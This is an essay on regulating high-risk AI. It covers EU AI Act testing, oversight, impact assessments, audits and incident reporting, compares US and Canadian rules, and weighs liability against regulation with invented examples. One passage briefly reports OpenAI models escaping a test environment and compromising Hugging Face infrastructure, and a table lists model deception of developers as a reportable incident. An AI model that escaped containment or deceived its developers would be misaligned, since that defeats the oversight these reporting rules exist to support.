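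The firm could require a higher score before flagging a minority claimant. Suppose this lowered the rate of wrong flags to 4% but also reduced the share of fraud detected in that group from 80% to 65%. About 129 fewer honest people would be investigated, and 48 more frauds would go undetected. Flags on minority claimants would then be correct 59% of the time, so the two groups would no longer match on that measure. Using different cut-offs for different ethnic groups may also be unlawful discrimination in itself.

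Someone therefore has to decide whether 7.5% against 4% is acceptable, because neither the Act nor the one harmonised standard published so far sets a limit. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could set numerical triggers. In their example, software that evaluates people's job performance would require further investigation if its scores consistently differed by 20% between protected groups. A rule like this would also have to specify how to calculate the difference. The fraud score's rate of wrong flags is 88% higher for the minority group than for the majority, but the gap is only 3.5 percentage points. A 20% trigger would therefore require an investigation if it measured the relative difference, but not if it measured the gap in percentage points.

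### Records and instructions

The test results go into the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires the provider to complete before the sale and keep up to date. The documentation must show how the system meets each requirement, and the provider must keep it available to authorities for ten years. Smaller firms can use a simplified form. The 2026 regulation extended this option to "small mid-caps", which Orrick describes as firms too large to count as small or medium-sized but with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

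The system must also record events automatically while it runs. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws say otherwise. Six months seems short for a fraud score, because a claimant who appeals a year after losing a benefit might find that the firm still has its test results but has deleted the record of what the system did in their case.

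Under Article 13, the instructions given to the agency must cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. They must describe its performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A firm would struggle to justify leaving this information out for a fraud score, but a cautious agency would require it in the contract rather than rely on the firm's judgement.

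### Human oversight, and the rules for police

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. In the invented test, 884 of the 1,700 flags were wrong. If live claims resembled the test claims, caseworkers who investigated properly would clear slightly more than half of the people flagged. An agency whose caseworkers cleared only one in ten would have good reason to suspect that they were just agreeing with the software.

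When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric features, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The logs must identify those people. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the two-person rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Police may therefore not have to follow the Act's most concrete requirement for human oversight, even though a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

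When police use live facial recognition in public places, the rules are stricter and come much closer to a licence than anything that applies to the fraud score. Article 5 bans this use except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, the country must have passed a law that permits it. The police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system and get permission for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if the request is refused.

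### The provider's own organisation

Article 17 requires a quality management system, which consists of written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, and names the responsibilities of managers and staff. Small firms can have simpler procedures, but the systems they sell must provide the same level of protection. A bank that develops its own credit-scoring system satisfies most of this article by following existing financial rules on internal governance. It still needs the Act's procedures for managing risk, monitoring the system after release and reporting serious incidents.

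The software firm can then carry out its conformity assessment and sell the score. If the agency had instead turned a general-purpose tool into a fraud score, the agency would become the provider and take on all these duties. Under the amended Article 25, the tool's original provider must supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many software companies will probably put that prohibition in their terms of sale. An agency that ignored it would then have duties it could hardly fulfil.

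### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The agency must do its own assessment under Article 27 before it first uses the score. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, an online copy of the provision. Banks that score people's credit and insurers that price life or health cover must also do this assessment. Critical infrastructure is exempt, so a grid company does not have to do one for the safety software it uses.

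The agency describes how it will use the score, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they could suffer. It also explains who will oversee the system and what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. In a useful assessment of the fraud score, the agency would state that honest minority claimants are more likely to face investigation, estimate how long their payments might stop, and commit to repaying them quickly. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a law firm's copy of the text, includes the duties to update outdated information and to notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The agency can rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's. It does not have to wait for the authority's approval.

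The Commission published a draft template in November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office drew it up with input from FRA and that the public can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an automated tool. The 2026 regulation lets them copy in or refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment that privacy law already requires.

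A common form will make assessments easier to compare and save small agencies time. It could also encourage staff to fill in boxes without thinking about the claimants, as Smuha and Yeung predicted in 2025 from the plan for an automated tool. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU objects to the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. How well the assessments protect people depends largely on whether anyone at the authority reads the notifications, so a short form that an inspector checks could well protect them better than a long, unread one.

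### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

Smuha and Yeung mainly object that the Act lets the provider judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although the people exposed to it may judge it very differently. The software firm loses a sale if it decides that 7.5% is too high, but the claimants lose income if it accepts that figure.

Smuha and Yeung do not think that standards bodies will solve this. The experts who write technical standards mostly come from engineering and computer science, and large companies have the most resources to take part. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard. Smuha and Yeung also doubt that a general test can measure a risk to fundamental rights, because courts look closely at each case to decide whether an interference with a right is justified. Yet a provider that follows a harmonised standard benefits from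 a presumption of conformity, so anyone who challenges its system has to prove that the system breaks the law.

The standards bodies apparently share some of these doubts. Pouget and Zuhdi report that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital-rights groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process. This makes it less likely that engineers on a committee will quietly decide what is fair. But if the standards set no threshold, each provider will set its own, which is the outcome that worries Smuha and Yeung most.

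One reply is that detailed law would go out of date sooner. AI techniques vary widely, and a legal limit written for today's fraud scores might make little sense for an AI agent that reads a claimant's whole file and writes a report. The original Act took more than three years to pass. Smuha and Yeung themselves give the usual argument for leaving details to firms, that firms understand their own systems best and no single rule suits them all.

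Defenders of the Act can also reply that courts and regulators have the final say, but these checks depend on someone noticing a problem first. The presumption of conformity is rebuttable, authorities can demand the provider's documentation and logs, and ordinary discrimination law still applies. However, a claimant knows at most that the agency investigated one claim, and will probably never see a table of error rates. Market surveillance authorities do not routinely inspect systems like the fraud score before their release.

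The Commission can also take a middle course between a rigid statute and each firm's discretion by issuing "common specifications", its own technical rules, which it can revise without passing a new act. Pouget and Zuhdi describe how it did this for tests that diagnose HIV and coronavirus infections, specifying the number of experiments, who should administer the test and the thresholds for acceptance. A fairness threshold would be harder to agree on than a threshold for detecting HIV, because the fraud score looks fair on one measure and unfair on another, whereas a patient's infection is a matter of fact. But this difficulty is a good reason for a public body to choose the measure openly. The objection to leaving the choice to providers therefore seems strong, and the reply about outdated law answers only part of it.

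### US federal agencies

US federal agencies have fewer duties, which come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21, orders agencies to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI by April 2026. It binds the agencies that use AI rather than the companies that sell it, and it does not cover private banks or utilities. It exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices and excludes national security systems altogether.

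Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights, safety or access to services. The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including police identification of suspects, safety-critical functions of infrastructure, and detection of fraud against government services. An official can overcome the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reverse that conclusion at any time, and OMB can ask to see it.

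A benefits agency might argue that its fraud score is not a principal basis for any decision or action, because caseworkers investigate every flag before they decide. M-25-21 leaves some room for this argument, but it also states that a use can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. EU law leaves much less room, because systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption.

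If the score is high-impact, the agency must follow seven practices:

- Test the system before use and plan how to reduce its risks.
- Complete an impact assessment.
- Monitor performance and harm while the system is in use.
- Train the staff who operate it.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
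- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment covers the expected benefits and costs, the quality of the data and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must then sign to accept the risk. The signature is useful because it identifies who considered the disparity acceptable. M-25-21 gives that official no more guidance on how much disparity to accept than the EU gives the software firm.

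Testing can be difficult when a vendor keeps its model secret. M-25-21 permits the agency to query the system and observe the answers, or to give the vendor test data and receive the results. An agency that uses the second method has to trust the vendor to run the test honestly.

The chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system after concluding in writing, based on a risk assessment specific to that system, that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must confirm each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification, as far as the law allows. These conditions make waivers visible, but because the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in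 the agency, they may find an impediment unacceptable rather easily. Pilots of limited scale and duration need no waiver, and M-25-21 does not define how limited they must be.

An agency that neither complies nor obtains a waiver must stop using the system. It faces no fine, and claimants cannot sue under M-25-21 because the memo creates no rights for the public. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on the chief AI officer and OMB.

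### Canada's scoring system

Canada uses a points system to set how strict the duties are. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it uses a system to make or support administrative decisions about people. Some questions concern risk, such as what the decision affects, how reversible its effects are and what data the system uses. Others concern mitigation, such as whom the department consulted and how it checks the quality of its data.

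Each answer earns points. The raw impact score is the department's risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool reduces the raw score by 15%. The final score places the system in one of four levels: I (up to 25%), II (26% to 50%), III (51% to 75%) or IV (76% and above).

Suppose a fraud-scoring system has a raw score of 58%, which would put it in level III. Strong mitigation multiplies that score by 0.85, which reduces it to 49.3% and moves the system to level II. Most importantly, the system may then decide without direct human involvement, whereas at level III a human must make the final decision. Under the original 2019 directive, which the Treasury Board has since amended several times, a department also had to send an explanation with every refusal at level III, but only on request at level II.

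It seems odd that good consultation and documentation can remove the requirement for a human decision. Mitigation may make a system safer, but it doesn't make a wrongly stopped benefit less serious for the claimant. The cut-offs are also abrupt. A raw score of 60% falls only to 51%, which is still level III, and a department with 79% of the mitigation points gets no reduction at all. A department near a boundary therefore has a reason to reconsider its more generous or more pessimistic answers.

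One advantage of this method over the EU's is that the government chose and published the questions, points and cut-offs. Anyone who thinks the directive undervalues the harm of losing a benefit can point to the relevant question and argue for more points. But the score only determines which procedures a department must follow. It sets no limit on wrong flags or on the difference between groups, so a Canadian department with the results in the table would still have to decide whether they were acceptable.

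## What compulsory audit and incident reporting require

Firms have an interest in passing the standards they set for themselves. Audits and incident reports limit their freedom to set those standards by involving people outside the team that built the system. However, EU law requires less outside auditing than the term "conformity assessment" might suggest, and many failures that matter a great deal to one claimant or loan applicant are too small to report.

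### Who checks the system

In a self-assessment, the provider's staff compare the system with the legal requirements. In a second-party review, a customer checks its supplier, for example when a benefits agency repeats a software firm's tests before buying the firm's fraud score. An independent audit is carried out by an organisation that neither built the system nor plans to use it.

The provider's staff know the system best but have the most to lose from a bad result. The agency has good reason to look for faults before it signs the contract, but less reason afterwards, when finding them would mean explaining why it bought the software. An independent auditor has no product to defend but may be lenient with a client that chooses and pays it. Researchers have studied this problem in experiments.

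Article 43 of the AI Act lets providers assess their own systems, with no outside review required before use, for every Annex III use except biometrics. Self-assessment covers fraud scores, credit scores, safety components in the electricity grid and most police software. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, confirms that it developed the system as documented, and then signs a declaration of conformity.

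A biometric system, such as face recognition software, must be assessed by a notified body (an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work) unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering the requirements. Only the quality management standard has been published, so no provider can currently avoid outside assessment this way. Once the other standards, which are late, are published, many providers will probably prefer to assess themselves, so outside audits of face recognition may be temporary.

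When police, migration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. But providers do their own assessment of police software that rates how reliable a piece of evidence is or how likely someone is to reoffend. The rule thus depends more on the technology than on the harm an error could cause. The European Union added a list of categories for outside assessors to the Act in 2026, and the only Annex III uses on it are likewise biometric ones, namely remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

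The 2026 regulation has different rules for companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is responsible for it, and the Commission assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays but can't seek out a lenient assessor. These rules exclude critical infrastructure.

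The case for self-assessment is mainly practical. An outside check on every credit model would cost money and slow updates, the EU was late in setting up its system of assessors, and authorities can still demand a provider's file later. Critics reply that authorities then depend too heavily on companies' word. Uuk describes an open letter from November 2026 in which campaign groups and researchers made this complaint about the most advanced AI models and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims. The complaint seems to apply at least as well to a benefits agency's fraud-scoring software, because far fewer outsiders examine it than examine a famous chatbot.

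### What an auditor can see

An auditor who receives only documents can check that the firm tested its fraud score, set its thresholds in advance and reported results for each group. They can also redo the arithmetic and notice if a group is missing, but they can't tell whether the firm dropped awkward claims from the test or whether it is selling the version it tested.

An auditor who can also send queries can test the system directly. They might submit pairs of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's surname or postcode and see whether the score changes. Such tests easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects one claim in 1,000, an auditor who sends 1,000 random claims has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 3,000 claims to reduce that chance to 5%. Invented claims can reveal inconsistent treatment, but they have no true answer, so the auditor needs past claims that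 investigators have resolved to measure how often the score is wrong. A dishonest provider could also recognise the auditor's account and connect it to a better version of the system.

An auditor with access to the model and its training data can look for causes. They might find that most of the fraud records came from neighbourhoods where investigators had always looked hardest, or that the model uses postcode as a substitute for ethnicity. They can also search deliberately for rare faults instead of relying on random claims to trigger them. But large neural networks are hard to interpret even with full access, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no fault exists.

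Even with full access to the model, an audit of the provider alone won't show whether caseworkers ever overrule the score or how long an investigation stops someone's payments, because the agency holds those records.

Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body starts with the documentation and can examine the training and test data where necessary. It can demand further tests or run its own. It may inspect the trained model, including its parameters, only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. This sequence protects trade secrets, but assessors may have to argue for access to the model before they have seen the evidence that would justify it.

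### What an audit report must contain

A thorough audit is of little use if readers cannot interpret its figures. Suppose a bank tests a credit model on 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in each group would repay a loan.

| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
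| Approved among those who would default | 2 of 40 (5%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |

The selection rate, the share of applicants approved, is 50% in both groups, so a report that gave only this figure would show no disparity. But the model refuses 40% of the reliable applicants in group B, compared with 20% in group A. The selection rates are equal only because it also approves more applicants in group B who will default. The two groups are equally creditworthy, so this disparity is mathematically avoidable. It arises because the model is worse at judging applicants in group B.

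A real bank would struggle to fill in this table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Selection rates don't require that information, which makes them convenient for laws such as New York City's bias-audit rules for hiring software. To estimate error rates, an auditor might ask the bank to lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, or check whether refused applicants repaid other lenders.

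Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes nine disclosures that would make such reports easier to interpret. Tomar simulated audits using American census survey data. Each audit compared an ordinary model with four methods for reducing bias and recommended one of the five. The disclosures answer three questions:

- What did the auditor compare? The report should list every method considered, the rule for choosing between them, and any methods that produced identical predictions.
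- How reliable is the comparison? It should give the amount by which results change when the auditor reruns the audit, the number of people whose ethnicity or sex is unknown, and whether some groups have more missing data than others.
- Who bears the cost? It should give the gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, the accuracy for the worst-served group, and how often the identity of that group changes between runs.

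A result can look very different once readers know how often rerunning the audit changes its recommendation. When Tomar hid some or all of the data on race and sex from the bias-reduction methods, the recommendation changed in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning an audit with complete data changed it in 54%. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the 54% reflects the instability of the whole audit, not just of the algorithms. An agency that saw only the 37% might spend its budget on collecting missing data when the audit itself was unstable.

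Accuracy figures can show that a model has become worse even though the gap in error rates between groups has narrowed. One method, which set separate cut-offs for each group, reduced the gap between combined groups by 8.7 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell by 13.3 points, and accuracy for the worst-served group also fell. On a measure that gives equal weight to positive and negative cases, the losses were smaller, at 5.7 and 3.2 points. A report that gave only the narrower gap would have left out these losses.

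Tomar kept complete data on race and sex for checking the results, which few real auditors have. The simulations therefore can't show how much uncertainty missing data would add to the error rates themselves. The nine disclosures also leave out basic facts a regulator would want, such as which version of the system the auditor tested, what access they had and who paid them. Without these, a regulator could mistake a review of the firm's paperwork for a full inspection.

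### When a failure becomes reportable

Audits will miss some faults, so Article 72 of the AI Act also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life after sale. They must follow a monitoring plan included in the technical documentation. The European Union's 2026 regulation gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan, only three months before these duties start for Annex III uses.

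The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states. The first report can be incomplete. Deployers that identify a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authority.

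It is often unclear which incidents count as serious. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but published only a draft that September. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The interpretations below come from the draft, and the final wording may differ.

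The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as possible incidents or malfunctions. Providers have to report them only if they lead to one of the harms in the Act. The link can be indirect, as when a bank refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. For fundamental rights, the Commission would limit reports to breaches that interfere with rights significantly and "on a large scale". Providers would have to report a credit model that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, but probably not one that misjudges a single applicant.

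The Commission justifies this filter by saying that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. But the people affected by a large-scale breach of rights usually see it as a series of small ones. The provider also has to report only once it concludes that its own system has broken the law, a conclusion its lawyers are unlikely to encourage.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the 2026 regulation postponed only other parts of the Act. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is probably nothing to report under Article 73 yet. Systems exempt from the high-risk duties because of their age will also be exempt from incident reporting, so if a private bank's old credit model causes serious harm in 2029, the bank may have no duty under the AI Act to report it.

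Companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office instead. The Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If an American company with a representative in Ireland sold a benefits system that harmed claimants in Portugal, the Office would have to inform the Irish authority, but the regulation doesn't expressly require it to inform the Portuguese one.

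### Deadlines under four laws

Banks and grid companies may have to report the same failure under other laws. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology failures at financial firms. Its NIS2 directive, which member states implement through national laws, covers cybersecurity in essential services such as energy and water. Both can apply when AI causes a computer failure, though neither is specifically about AI. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California followed that September with its frontier AI law, SB 53, which covers only developers of the most powerful models.

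| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Provider to the market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
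| DORA, Article 19 and its technical rules | A major technology incident, judged by factors such as clients affected, duration and cost | Financial firm to its supervisor | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; update within 72 hours of the first notice; final report within a month of the update |
| NIS2, Article 23 | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Essential or important organisation to the national cyber-incident team or another authority | Early warning within 24 hours; notification within 72 hours; final report a month after the notification |
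| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

DORA and the EU AI Act mostly cover different failures at a bank. If the bank's credit model goes offline and lending stops, the bank may have to report under DORA within hours. If the model works but unlawfully rejects applicants from one ethnic group, DORA probably doesn't apply, and the AI Act allows 15 days to report it. The AI Act also reduces duplicate reporting. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, it needs to report only breaches of fundamental rights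 under Article 73.

### A power cut at 09:00 on Monday

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 6 March 2028, software that distributes load on an electricity network sends a wrong command and cuts power to 200,000 homes. A grid company uses the software, which it bought from a software firm in January. The grid company notices immediately and calls the firm. Power returns that afternoon, but a transformer has burned out and nobody knows how long it will take to replace. The deadlines would be:

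- **Monday:** the grid company informs the software firm and then the market surveillance authority, if it considers the incident serious.
- **Tuesday, 09:00:** the grid company sends its early warning under NIS2, stating whether it suspects an attack and whether other countries could be affected.
- **Wednesday, end of the day:** the software firm sends an initial report under the AI Act. The draft guidance tells firms to do so within two days if they are unsure whether a disruption is irreversible.
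- **Thursday, 09:00:** the grid company sends its fuller NIS2 notification, with a first assessment of severity and impact.
- **9 April:** the grid company sends its final NIS2 report, if it sent the notification on Thursday.

If the power cut killed someone who relied on a ventilator at home, the firm would have until 16 March to report the death. If it caused serious harm to someone's health or property but no death or irreversible disruption, the deadline would be 21 March.

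Whether the two-day deadline applies therefore depends more on the damage to the transformer than on the number of homes without power. The European Commission's draft guidance treats a disruption as irreversible if, for instance, it destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available or disables a substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that ended by the evening without lasting damage would normally not qualify, even if it affected a whole country. NIS2 would still apply, so the cybersecurity authority would learn of the failure, but the authority that supervises AI might not.

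If both laws apply, two companies will report the same failure to two authorities. If the grid company built the software itself, it might not have to file the AI Act's infrastructure report, provided NIS2 counts as equivalent. The draft guidance makes this less certain, because it also treats an irreversible disruption that a provider has reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act. An attack would require another report, because manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents in digital products since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

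The software firm will want to fix the fault quickly, but doing so could destroy evidence. During an investigation, Article 73 requires the firm to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft guidance gives software updates and changes to log files as examples. The firm would do well to send a short report on Monday instead of using its full two days. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

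### Publicity, near misses and punishment

The European Commission wants incident reports to provide early warning, hold providers accountable, lead to quick corrections and build public trust. These aims conflict to some extent, because engineers may be more candid in confidential reports, which do little to build public trust.

Publishing a security flaw before anyone has repaired it could also help attackers, and companies worry about revealing trade secrets. But people harmed by a system often need to know about its faults to challenge a decision, and researchers can find patterns that a small authority overlooks. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and requires its Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Under the AI Act, national authorities pass reports to the Commission and inform equality bodies and similar authorities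 about breaches of rights, but Article 73 gives claimants no right to see the reports. Security justifies delaying publication until the provider has fixed the fault, but hardly justifies permanent secrecy. The case for publication is strongest for benefits agencies and police forces, because people can't choose to deal with a different one.

Another disagreement concerns near misses, failures that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Act requires reports only when harm has occurred, whereas NIS2 also covers incidents "capable of" causing severe disruption. Aviation has a confidential reporting system because reports of near misses can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. But such reports could overwhelm an authority, since every wrong flag that a caseworker corrects is arguably a near miss, and the invented fraud score produced 884 wrong flags in a single test. A duty to report near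 misses makes more sense for electricity grids, where they are rarer and the possible harm is greater. Benefits agencies could report totals instead.

General-purpose models fall under a separate reporting duty in Article 55, and recent incidents show that whether an incident must be reported can depend on the definition. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), a legal commentary, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and where these affected the EU, so the reports it already had were probably incomplete.

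The hardest question is whether authorities should be able to use a report to punish the company that sent it. Suppose a fault carries a fine F, the authority has a probability q of discovering an incident that the company hides, and hiding it carries an extra fine G. Reporting costs the company F, while hiding costs q(F + G) on average. A company that cares only about fines will report if:

G > F × (1 − q)/q

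With a fine of €1 million and a 20% chance of discovery, the extra fine for failing to report must exceed €4 million to make reporting less expensive than concealment. If the authority halves the original fine for companies that report, the extra fine needs to exceed only €1.5 million. Full immunity would make reporting more attractive still, but a careless company could then escape punishment by reporting. Halving the fine looks like a better compromise, although this calculation ignores companies' worries about lawsuits and their reputations.

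EU law gives organisations that report incidents only limited protection. Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's article, notes that the Commission takes a similar position on general-purpose models, for which a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither protection prevents a fine for the fault itself. The penalty for not reporting also varies. The AI Act's list of duties with EU-wide maximum fines omits incident reporting (Article 73), so each member state largely decides the penalty, except where the AI Office is in charge and can impose the EU-level fines. In a country with low fines and few inspectors, hiding a biased fraud score may well be cheaper than reporting it.

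## Economic arguments for and against a mandate

A company deciding whether to report a fault weighs the likely fine for hiding it against the consequences of admitting it, and it makes a similar calculation when deciding how much to spend on preventing faults. If it had to bear all the harm its system could do, self-interest would lead it to spend roughly the right amount, and a mandate would mostly add paperwork. Economists who favour mandates therefore have to explain why companies and agencies bear less than the full harm. Opponents point to regulators' limited knowledge and the cost of rules.

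### Why organisations may take too little care

One argument for a mandate is that AI systems often harm people who did not choose them, such as benefits claimants wrongly flagged for fraud or burglary suspects misidentified by face-matching software. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. A benefits agency has too little reason to be careful because it keeps the savings from the fraud it catches, while honest claimants go through needless investigations. The argument is weaker for a bank, which loses interest income whenever its credit model refuses a reliable borrower. But if the model misjudges a small group of applicants, the bank may lose too little to notice.

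Buyers may also be unable to judge how safe a system is. The vendor knows how it trained and tested the model, while a small agency sees only a demonstration and a brochure. If buyers can't tell careful vendors from careless ones, they won't pay extra for care. This alone doesn't justify a mandate, because a large bank can test a vendor's model on its own past loans, and a voluntary certificate would let careful vendors show interested buyers that they are careful. But a buyer has little reason to ask for a certificate when the harm falls on someone else, so this argument for a mandate depends heavily on the one about externalities.

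Competition can further discourage testing. If two vendors bid for the same contract and one has spent €300,000 on extra testing, an agency that chooses on price will pick the other. Both vendors might prefer a rule that required everyone to test. This pressure affects the firms that supply benefits agencies and grid operators more than the agencies and operators themselves, most of which have no competitors.

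### A precaution that a firm declines

Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would do €100 million of harm. The expected harm is €1 million a year. A precaution that costs €300,000 a year and halves the chance of failure would reduce expected harm by €500,000 a year, a net gain to society of €200,000 a year.

If the firm would bear only 40% of the harm, through lawsuits, repairs and lost business, the precaution would save it €200,000 but cost it €300,000, so the firm would not take it. A mandate requiring the precaution would leave society €200,000 better off, because the precaution prevents €500,000 of harm at a cost of €300,000.

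This gain disappears if documents, audits and delays add €200,000 to the cost of the precaution, which brings the total to the break-even point of €500,000. If the total reaches €600,000, the mandate loses society €100,000 a year. The mandate would also be wasteful if the firm bore more than 60% of the harm, because the firm would then take the precaution anyway.

A mandate alone doesn't make compliance worthwhile for a firm that saves €100,000 a year by ignoring it. If the authority has a 5% chance of detecting the violation, the fine must exceed €2 million (€100,000 ÷ 0.05) before complying is cheaper. Each extra €100,000 in paperwork costs raises the necessary fine by another €2 million, because a firm that ignores the mandate avoids those costs too. South Korea's maximum fine of roughly $20,000 would be too low in this example even if the authority caught every violation. In practice,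 many firms obey laws out of habit, principle or concern for their reputation, so the calculation probably exaggerates how large fines need to be.

### Liability or regulation

Instead of imposing a mandate, a legislature could try to raise the firm's 40% share by making it easier for victims to sue. The economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, gives four conditions that determine whether liability after the harm or regulation before it works better:

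- whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether victims would sue
- how much each system costs to administer.

A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out the effects of the first three. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident would do. Society wants the firm to minimise

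x + p(x) × h

but under liability alone the firm minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the firm's assets. The firm can't pay more than it owns, so it disregards any harm above y. If the firm in the example has €80 million in assets and a 50% chance of facing a lawsuit, it expects to pay €40 million for a €100 million failure. That is one way to arrive at 40%.

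Regulation has a different weakness in this model. The regulator can't see how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard for all of them based on the average risk. Low-risk firms then spend too much on precautions and high-risk firms too little. Suppose a second firm runs a similar system whose failure would do only €20 million of harm. The same €300,000 precaution would prevent €100,000 of expected harm, a net loss of €200,000. That loss would cancel the gain from the first firm, so a mandate covering both would bring society no net benefit.

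In the model, regulation works better than liability when lawsuits are improbable, firms have few assets, or firms are much alike. When liability works fairly well but not perfectly, the best policy combines the two. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it otherwise would, because the threat of a lawsuit leads riskier firms to exceed it. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), the paper's final version, stresses that using both is generally better.

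Applying the four conditions to AI requires some guesswork, but the three kinds of organisation look rather different:

| Condition | Benefits agency | Bank | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Split between the vendor, which knows the model, and the agency, which knows the claimants | The bank knows most, from its loan records | The operator knows its own network best |
| Ability to pay | Good, but with taxpayers' money | Good for individual claims, doubtful in a financial crisis | Doubtful after a long blackout |
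| Chance of a lawsuit | Low, because claimants rarely learn what a score did | Low for discrimination, which one applicant can't see | Higher, because everyone notices a blackout, though many losses are small |
| Administrative costs | One test may cost less than thousands of small lawsuits | Supervisors already inspect the bank | An authority has few operators to inspect |

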